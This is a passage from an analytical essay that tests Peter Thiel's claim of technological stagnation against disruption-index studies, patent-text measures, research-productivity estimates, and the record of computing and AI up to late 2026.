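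Old contracts also delay the benefit. A German household that put panels on its roof in early 2011 gets almost 29 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour it sells until the end of 2031, while new German solar farms accept about 5 cents. Germans will therefore keep paying for expensive early panels for several more years, though the money now comes from the federal budget instead of a charge on their electricity bills.

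Policy can also make renewable power more expensive than it has to be. Breakthrough Journal argues that payments for rooftop solar power and state requirements to buy renewable power have raised American electricity prices, while wind and solar farms built without such requirements are associated with slightly lower prices. In research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Ryan Wiser and colleagues (2025) also found that state requirements and generous payments to rooftop solar owners raised prices in several states, but that wind and solar farms built for commercial reasons had little effect.

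## Measuring new ideas in papers and patents

The falling cost of solar power shows how far engineers can improve an old technology, but not whether fundamental advances are becoming rarer. In a talk that Ngo and Nixon excerpt, Thiel complains that people discuss the speed of science "with little precision". Researchers have tried to be more precise by tracking which works later authors cite, comparing the wording of patents, and dividing the pace of progress by the number of people working on it.

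### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, is based on the assumption that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. To score a paper or patent, researchers find the later works, usually from the next five years, that cite it or its predecessors (the works it cites). Each later work counts as +1 if it cites only the paper or patent being scored, −1 if it cites both that and a predecessor, and 0 if it cites only predecessors. The index is the average of these values, so it runs from −1 to +1.

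Suppose there are ten later works. Six cite only the paper, three cite it together with its predecessors, and one cites only the predecessors:

(6 × 1 + 3 × (−1) + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.3

Researchers call high-scoring works disruptive and low-scoring works consolidating. These terms only roughly match fundamental advances and refinements. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. David Baltimore's 1970 paper scores −0.55, even though it showed that some viruses copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of what most biologists expected.

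Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. Average scores fell steeply in every broad field. These are some of their figures:

| | Starting year | Score then | Score in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | 1945 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
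| Physical science papers | 1945 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Computer and communications patents | 1980 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Drug and medical patents | 1980 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The language of titles changed too. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance".

The overall decline fits Thiel's account better than the details do. Papers' scores fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, when he thinks science was healthy. Scores for computer patents fell almost as far as those for other patents, although he exempts computing from the stagnation. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, while the number of ordinary ones grew enormously. If the index is right, science produced about as many breakthroughs each year as before, but needed far more scientists to produce them. This supports Thiel's claim about the falling productivity of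 the average researcher more than his claim that progress has slowed.

### Missing references

If a database lists no references for a paper, the index can't count later work that cites the paper's predecessors, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in the data Park and colleagues had used scored exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left these works out of a chart of the scores, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

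A simple example shows how missing references could create a decline. Suppose correctly recorded papers always average 0.02, but 30% of early records lack their references and score 1. The early average is then:

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31

If better record-keeping later cuts the share of faulty records to 3%, the average falls to about 0.05, so disruptiveness seems to have dropped by 84% even though scientists are doing the same kind of work as before.

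Holst and colleagues then looked up a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and a score of 1. In the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) that the 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, and not from Web of Science, the commercial one behind their main results. Web of Science contained 48 of those papers and recorded references for 45 of them. They also found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet works they could classify weren't research. The sample included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some of the *Captain Underpants* children's books. So the check on papers provides little evidence about Web of Science. The check on patents is more damaging because both teams used the same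 patent database.

Park and colleagues also argue that some important works, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, really have no references. Removing every perfect score, as Holst and colleagues did with the Web of Science data, therefore removes some real breakthroughs along with the faulty records.

The most useful part of the reply is a test using the critics' own statistical model, which separates works with no recorded references from the rest. Papers' scores still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and patents' scores by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance. But the fall for papers is less than a quarter of either of the original drops, which were 0.48 in social science and 0.36 in physical science. The comparison isn't exact, because the model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer lists of references.

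Both teams published their arguments in Nature on 12 August 2026. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. An average paper scores 0.040 and a Nobel-winning one 0.131, a gap of only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, which suggests that the index doesn't distinguish great discoveries very well.

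Holst and colleagues seem to have moderated their claim as well. The title of their Nature article says only that faulty data "can partially drive" the measured decline. Their university, VUB, still maintains that correcting the data removes almost all of the decline, but adds that this doesn't prove science is becoming more groundbreaking. Missing references probably explain much of the decline originally measured in papers. The decline in patents looks more robust but is also uncertain. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Jeffrey Macher and colleagues restored citations missing from the patent data and found that disruption had risen in several fields related to information technology.

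### Whether the index measures originality

Even with perfect records, scores might fall because papers now cite more references. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing each of its references. If the paper has 10 references, the chance of citing at least one is 18% (1 − 0.98^10). If it has 40, the chance is 55%, so the paper with 40 will usually score lower even if it is just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) call this problem citation inflation. After adjusting for it, they found that disruptiveness may have increased between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist.

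Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that this analysis starts in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline. Their paper, which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, lists 105 studies of trends in disruption, a large majority of which found a decline. The exceptions include studies of fetal surgery, AI research after 2014, and highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology. Some of the studies measure disruption without citations, by comparing the features of cars and mobile phones, the sound of Brazilian *forró* music, or images of Japanese woodblock prints.

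That variety makes it less likely that the decline is purely a database error, but it also makes the decline harder to use as evidence for Thiel's claim. Regulation and peer review, for example, are unlikely to explain why woodblock prints became less original. In the study of mobile phones, each company's first products had the highest scores. Early works in any field may tend to score well because they have few predecessors, with scores falling as more work accumulates. If so, a falling average could mean that most fields are getting older rather than that people have become less inventive.

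Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, used country figures from another study to show that the index can give odd results. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries in science, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may be replacing widely shared references with local ones. They also note that a paper with only three relevant later works can score 0.33, even if nobody considers it important.

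The problem may be worse in the social sciences. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a paper by Jens Newig and colleagues, who argue that high scores in these fields often come from missing citations or from old ideas with new names.

Researchers have also tested the index on review articles, which summarise earlier work and so ought to be less disruptive than the papers they cover. An earlier study found that they were. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) excluded papers with no recorded references and found the reverse, with reviews scoring −0.006 and the papers they cited −0.007. The difference is tiny, but the index should have separated the two groups easily.

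### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

Patent citations have other problems. The American patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947, so Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent got its first recorded citation in 1956. Examiners, as well as applicants, add citations. Some citations also seem irrelevant. For example, several patents on proteins that bind to DNA cite a patent on a way of swinging on a swing, granted to a five-year-old boy in 2002.

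Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, avoided citations and compared the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They looked for patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones:

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

They gave more weight to words that were rare when the earlier patent in each pair appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so sharing that phrase with later patents counts heavily in its favour. A 1990 patent on a car ignition system gets little credit for the same phrase, because tens of thousands of patents had already used it.

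This method identifies inventions that lead to many refinements. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent, for example, had no close predecessors but sixteen close successors within five years. Kelly and colleagues tested the measure on about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked higher than 74% of all patents by this measure and 54% by citations. But the famous patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

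Kelly and colleagues adjusted the scores for the average in each year, called the top 10% breakthroughs, and counted them per head of the American population. They found three waves:

| Wave | Main fields |
|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | Electric light, telephones, railways |
| 1920–1935 | Plastics, chemicals, manufacturing |
| 1985 to the end of the data in 2010 | Computing, telecommunications, genetics |

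These dates don't fit Thiel's well. The 1950s and 1960s, which he treats as the last years of rapid progress, fall between waves, and the latest wave began well into his period of stagnation. A delay between invention and its economic effects could explain part of this mismatch. The breakthroughs of 1920 to 1935 would then have helped make the middle of the century prosperous. Kelly and colleagues find that productivity tends to grow faster in the ten years after their index rises. But by the same reasoning, the wave since 1985 should have produced a longer boom than the one that ended in 2004.

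The fields of the important patents fit Thiel's account better than their dates do, since computing and telecommunications belong to what he calls the world of bits. But genetics does not belong to that world. The important patents of the 1980s and 1990s include methods for combining and copying DNA, which drug companies and hospitals use to make medicines and run tests.

The latest wave may also partly reflect growth in patenting. The number of American patents granted each year roughly tripled between 1985 and 2010, while the population grew by about 30%. Even if breakthroughs had stayed a constant share of patents, their number per head would have more than doubled. This is less of a problem for the two earlier waves, because patents per head hardly changed between 1870 and 1930. Wu and colleagues cite another analysis of patent text, by Donald Bowen and others, which found that the disruptive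 potential of American patents had instead fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

### How many researchers it takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher produces instead of judging individual inventions. They start from a simple equation:

growth from new ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

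Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of roughly 35% a year. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but by the mid-2010s it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

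They found declines in farming too. For maize, research productivity fell by roughly 6% to 10% a year between 1969 and 2009, depending on whether they counted all research on the crop or only the work on better seeds. But research productivity for cotton rose on the broader count.

In medicine, the number of new drugs approved for a given amount of research fell by 3.5% a year, according to MIT Sloan. At that rate it halves every 20 years, whereas Scannell and colleagues found that it halved every nine. The estimates differ partly because Bloom and colleagues, who produced the first one, adjusted spending for researchers' rising pay, while Scannell and colleagues adjusted it for ordinary inflation. Measured by years of life saved per published study, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so a new line of research may get easier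 before it gets harder.

Bloom and colleagues' findings support Thiel's complaint that the average scientist achieves less, but they don't show that technology has slowed. Chips improved at much the same rate throughout, because companies hired more researchers. The timing of the decline also fits poorly with Thiel's dates. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the American economy has halved about every 13 or 14 years since the 1930s, so the decline began long before Woodstock or the oil shock.

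Their method also assumes that a researcher who is as productive as before should produce the same percentage growth. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why that should be the benchmark. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling meant adding 2,300. By 2014 many processors had over a billion, so doubling meant adding more than 400,000 times as many, with 18 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become more than 20,000 times as productive. That probably exaggerates progress, since nobody gets 20,000 times as much use out of a computer. The benchmark also matters for maize, because American yields have risen by about the same number of bushels each year, so their percentage growth has fallen.

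Alston and Pardey (2022) also object, in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the number of researchers in the same year, even though a new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread. This delay could affect the measured trend if growth in the number of researchers had sped up or slowed down. If that growth had always been steady, the delay wouldn't create a decline, because the comparison would be wrong by the same proportion every year. Alston and Pardey also treat knowledge as losing value over time. In farming, some research only keeps yields from falling as pests and diseases adapt, so a count of yield gains misses part of what researchers achieve.

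A newer study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), questions whether ideas have become scarcer. It covers 45 years of patents by American companies and finds that the average number of patents for a given amount of research rose. The link between a company's patents and the growth of its output per worker stayed fairly steady, which makes it less likely that companies were simply patenting smaller ideas. Patent counts still leave out ideas that companies keep secret or never try to protect.

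### Solar cells and wind turbines

Patents can also show what kind of refinement an industry is doing. In *Technology Life-Cycles in the Energy Sector*, Huenteler, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied what inventors work on after an industry settles on a standard design. They traced citations between patents on solar cells and wind turbines from 1963 to 2009.

Early solar power patents mostly concerned the product itself, and a surge of patents on manufacturing cells followed. This is typical of mass-produced goods. A solar panel has few components, and factories make cells by the thousand on automated lines, so companies compete mainly by producing them more cheaply. Manufacturers also don't need to be near their customers, which fits the later move of most production to China.

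Inventors of wind turbines kept changing the product, shifting their attention from one part of the machine to another. A turbine has several thousand components, and changing one can require changing others. Manufacturers also learn a lot from how turbines perform in use. Larger factories and automation therefore helped less than they did in solar power, which may be one reason solar costs have fallen faster.

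These findings support Bruce Gibney's description of wind and solar power as incremental, since both industries had settled on a basic design and were refining it. But he could not have judged from the patents how much those refinements would be worth. The data end in 2009, when solar electricity was still expensive, and a patent on a cheaper way to make a cell could easily look minor.

None of these measures can show how useful an invention is. Citations and shared wording show what other scientists and inventors paid attention to, not how many people used the result or what they gained from it. Research productivity comes closer when researchers measure it in crop yields or years of life, but a count of new drugs gives a cure the same weight as a slightly better headache pill. A patent's measured importance is only weakly related even to its commercial value. Kelly and colleagues compared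 patents granted to the same company in the same year and field, and found that one in the top tenth for importance was worth less than 0.5% more to investors than an average one.

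## Computing and AI as the exception

Thiel has never claimed that computing stagnated. In his 2012 debate with Schmidt, he called its progress "incremental but relentless". The wording is odd because his firm's manifesto criticizes wind and solar power for being incremental. He argues that progress in one field isn't enough, and since about 2015 he has had to decide whether AI changes that.

### A narrow cone of progress

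In his 2019 conversation with Eric Weinstein, which Ngo and Nixon excerpt, Thiel describes "a narrow cone of progress" around computing and says that people who work with atoms feel left behind. He asks how good a society can be if it has a working *Star Trek* computer and nothing else from the show.

Thiel told Bill Kristol in 2014 that people tend to infer general success from a specific one. They see that Facebook is a great business and conclude that the whole country must be inventive. Thiel thinks a specific success can instead be a symptom of general failure. He doesn't blame Facebook or Twitter for this, since neither company stopped anyone else from building a better reactor.

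Uber is his most concrete example. In 2016 he called it a "second-best solution" for cities that had vetoed fast trains and run out of parking. That may be true of San Francisco, but Uber also does very well in cities with good trains. New York and London were among the five metropolitan areas that produced nearly a quarter of its ride bookings in 2018.

Thiel also thinks devices stop people from noticing how little else has changed. He told Kristol that people in New York use mobile phones while riding "a 19th-century subway system" (the subway opened in 1904, but that doesn't weaken his point). In a 2022 interview quoted on The Scholar's Stage, he said the iPhone distracts people from how "unchanging and static" their surroundings are.

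There is little evidence that phones have kept people from noticing the stagnation. If they had, people should feel fairly cheerful about the future, yet Thiel told The Harvard Salient that millennials and their parents expect the younger generation to do worse. He gave a simpler explanation to the Hoover Institution when he asked how anyone should weigh a smoother iPhone against the lack of a flying car. People may have been slow to notice a slowdown because such different gains and disappointments are hard to add up.

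Thiel also has doubts about computing itself. In 2014 he said that email had changed how people communicate but took up so much time that it made them only moderately more productive. He added that information technology shows up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economist Robert Solow had made the same joke about computers in 1987, less than ten years before American productivity began to grow rapidly.

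### Computers in physical industries

Jochen Scholl objects in *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* that the internet and AI are not trivial digital innovations. Many of the best advances in physical technology since 1970 support him because they depend on computing. A Falcon 9 booster can land because its computers keep recalculating its path. MRI scanners pick up radio signals that software turns into images doctors can read. Sequencing machines read DNA in many millions of fragments, which a computer then assembles. Shale drillers use sensors and models of the rock to steer a drill bit that is miles away.

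Thiel could respond that if computers were helping every industry and most industries still slowed down, the other sources of progress must have weakened even more than the figures suggest.

Tanner Greer considers computers less important than Scholl does. He regards wealth as energy put to human use and writes that information technologies only "coordinate, organize, and calibrate existing modes of production". The internet, for example, made plane tickets easier to buy but did not make planes faster. Greer therefore expects little from supercomputers in the long run. He has more hope for nanotechnology and bioengineered materials, which could change what people build with.

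His view of wealth doesn't fit well with the American record. Energy use per person has fallen by about a fifth since 1973, while output per person has more than doubled after inflation. Americans now import many goods made with energy used abroad, but too few to explain the difference. Better coordination can also have large physical effects. Reusing rockets, which is largely a matter of control, did much to cut the price of reaching orbit. Greer is more convincing when he says that computers won't bring back the growth rates of countries that were replacing mud with concrete, since no country has grown by 10% a year because of software.

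### What Thiel has said about AI

In the 2010s Thiel thought AI was overrated. In 2015 he told Cowen that it was further off than people believed, and that since everyone cited the same example, self-driving cars, "maybe there's not that much to it". In 2016 he complained to Kristol that "AI" could mean anything from the next computer to the last one humans would ever build. He also recalled that people in 1970, and again in 1980, had promised machines that understood language within a decade.

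Thiel guessed that self-driving cars might raise American GDP by 5%, and found it "strangely unambitious" that nobody could describe a bigger change. But 5% over ten years is about 0.5% a year, which is faster than total factor productivity grew in the decade after 2004. One such technology could have made up about a third of the growth America had lost since 1970.

By 2019 Thiel was using productivity growth to test claims about automation. He told Weinstein that the two were the same question, so if machines were really taking over people's work, it would show in the productivity numbers. He expected runaway automation to produce economic growth of 3% to 4% a year. Productivity was weak at the time and unemployment was about 3.6%, so he thought people should worry about too little automation instead of too much. He was right about the 2010s, but as electricity showed, a technology can become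 important decades before it passes this test.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed Thiel's view of AI. He told The Spectator in *'I've been allergic to AI for a long time'* (2025) that large language models can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, and that people had seen this as the goal of AI for 70 years. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test in which judges chatted with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character.

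Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (2026) reports that Thiel told Cowen in 2024 that AI threatened technical jobs more than creative ones. That August, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he talked mostly about whether people would allow AI to continue. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* reports that he found the "scary, dystopian AI narrative" more compelling and thought that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often focuses on the dangers of AI, were "winning the arguments". He also remarked that people fear dangerous drugs but not video games. That difference may help explain why regulators left computing alone for so long, and AI is perhaps the first software to frighten a large part of the public.

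In June 2025 Douthat asked Thiel how big AI was. Thiel called it "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He tentatively put it "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late '90s". He thought the internet had added perhaps 1% a year to GDP growth for 10 or 15 years, and he wasn't sure AI would be enough to end the stagnation.

He also doubted that a lack of intelligence was the main thing holding society back. He said Silicon Valley is fixated on IQ, but many clever people achieve little because society doesn't know what to do with them. If he is right, adding clever machines may not help much either.

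### The only candidate, and whether it is enough

Thiel claims that AI is the only thing that might end the stagnation. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises him as thinking that no other technology is promising enough. He told The Spectator in December 2025 that if society had "no other vector of growth", people would be "out of our minds not to take it".

Thiel also claims that AI may be too small to end the stagnation. In the same interview he said it wasn't big enough to solve America's budget deficit. He expected a few large companies to collect much of the profit, and thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to help them.

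His own numbers support the second claim. If AI adds as much as he thinks the internet did, and all of it counts as productivity growth, the American rate would rise from the 0.4% a year that Gordon and Fernald both found after 2004 to about 1.4%. That is a great improvement, but it is still below the 1.9% or 2% of the decades before 1970. The deficit works out similarly. An extra 1% a year for 15 years makes the economy about 16% larger:

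1.01^15 ≈ 1.16

The federal government collects about 17% of GDP, so if GDP were 16% higher, revenue would rise by about 2.7% of the original GDP (0.16 × 17%). The deficit is about 6% of GDP, so the extra revenue would cover less than half of it, even if spending didn't rise.

The claim that AI is the only candidate for ending the stagnation is weaker. Cheap solar panels, reusable rockets, gene editing and the new obesity drugs all relied partly on computers, but none came from the recent AI boom. Each may be too small to end the stagnation alone, but Thiel suspects the same of AI.

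Thiel seems to have become more optimistic in 2026. According to *Peter Thiel*, an AI-assisted summary on the interview site CEO Interviews, he told Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, that September that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation. He still thought that progress in the physical world of "atoms" had slowed since the 1970s, but noted that people were now debating whether AI was moving too fast.

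Thiel opposes any pause in AI development. *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* (Seyfferth, 2026) quotes him in German as saying that we must step on the accelerator as hard as possible. In closed lectures in Nashville that autumn, he presented AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government". *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) points out that this puts him at odds with the people who build the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him.

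Thiel's position is a little awkward. Slowing AI down by a year or two would do little harm if it is only as big as the internet was, and if it is big enough to end the stagnation, it is probably big enough to be dangerous. He saw the danger in 2016, when he compared an AI that could outthink any human to aliens landing on Earth and said the first question would be whether they were friendly.

The public backlash against AI may also be evidence of progress, at least by one of Thiel's standards. He told The Harvard Salient that he opposes Luddites, people who want to destroy machines, but sees their presence as a sign of "some actual progress". In Nashville he complained that AI was politically unpopular.

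### The record in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result seems to support Thiel's remark to Cowen about technical work.

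AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

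That month the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This makes Thiel's comparison of AI to the internet look too low. If companies can add researchers by running more copies of a program, the falling productivity per scientist that he complains about is much less of an obstacle, at least in fields where the experiments also run on computers.

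So far, though, these achievements are in bits, since a proof is text and the freelance projects produce files for clients. The result of Thiel's 2019 test is still unclear. Output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic, but growth in total factor productivity has not clearly sped up.

### Drugs, materials and machines

Biology has the most impressive examples of AI affecting the physical world. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years, and DeepMind has published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

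Developing a medicine takes much more than knowing a protein's shape, however. Rentosertib, a treatment for a deadly lung-scarring disease, is among the first drugs for which AI helped to choose both the target in the body and the molecule. Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 71 patients for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but fewer than twenty people took the highest dose, and the trial was too short to show whether they would live longer.

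Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at a larger number of molecules that AI had helped to discover. Between 80% and 90% of them passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% succeeded. This is similar to the rate for other drugs, although only ten molecules had got that far. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe enough to test, but it may not yet be much better than people at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

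Even perfectly designed drugs would need years of trials. Some of that delay is biological, even if Thiel might see it as proof of his point about the FDA, because no trial can show in a month whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years.

Results in materials science are more disputed. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, with AI planning the recipes and interpreting the results. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that the software had misread many of the measurements and that several of the supposedly new compounds were versions of known ones. The weak point was identifying the products, since the robots had mixed and baked the powders without trouble.

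The evidence is strongest for driverless cars, because they have driven so many miles. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human drivers' records in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. If that holds up on roads everywhere, the technology could prevent most road deaths, so Thiel's 2019 dismissal seems harsh.

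General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If each part counts as one attempt, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail 40 times, and someone would have to be there to deal with the failures.

AI also depends on physical infrastructure. Thiel told The Spectator that data centres might push up inflation, because regulation makes it hard to build the power supply they need. The stagnation he describes therefore affects his hopes for AI, since computing, which kept advancing, now needs more from energy, one of the fields he says stagnated.

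### An invention of the 1950s

Modern AI rests on neural networks, and Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, demonstrated a simple one in 1958. His perceptron multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. It answered 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 if it did not:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > threshold, otherwise 0

Rosenblatt didn't choose the weights by hand. After each answer, the machine corrected them:

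new weight = old weight + (right answer − output) × input

If it answered 0 when it should have answered 1, the weights on all the active inputs went up, so a similar case was more likely to get a 1 next time. After 50 attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

Today's models also multiply inputs by weights and adjust the weights to reduce errors. Three later steps made them far more capable. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a network with many layers contributed to an error. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that learns which other words in a text matter for interpreting each word. Companies then made the networks much larger. Rosenblatt's machine had a few hundred light sensors, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion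 weights in 2020.

If only a new working principle counts, AI is a refinement, though backpropagation and the transformer are new enough to make this arguable. A specialist in 1972 could have followed the arithmetic but probably would not have believed the result, because most researchers had given up on neural networks by then. If the test is whether people can do something nobody could do before, AI is clearly a fundamental advance, since mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

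Bell Labs demonstrated its silicon solar cell in 1954, only four years before Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron. Gibney calls solar power long-established and counts this against it, but by the same reasoning AI is long-established too. Thiel could reply that AI has gained new abilities, while a solar panel still does what it did then, for far less money. That is a real difference, but it is a difference in what the technologies can do rather than in the age of their designs.

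Thiel told The Harvard Salient it was "shocking" how little universities had contributed to AI in the past decade. He is partly right, since the transformer came from a company. But companies built on work that came largely from universities, and the US Navy paid for the perceptron.

Neural networks, like CRISPR, were easy to overlook in 2011. When Thiel published "The End of the Future" that year, they were more than fifty years old and had twice failed to meet expectations. A year later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered one in the leading image-recognition contest. It got 15% of the images wrong, while the runner-up got 26% wrong. They had trained it on two graphics cards of a kind developed for video games, the sort of computer use that Thiel criticizes as trivial.
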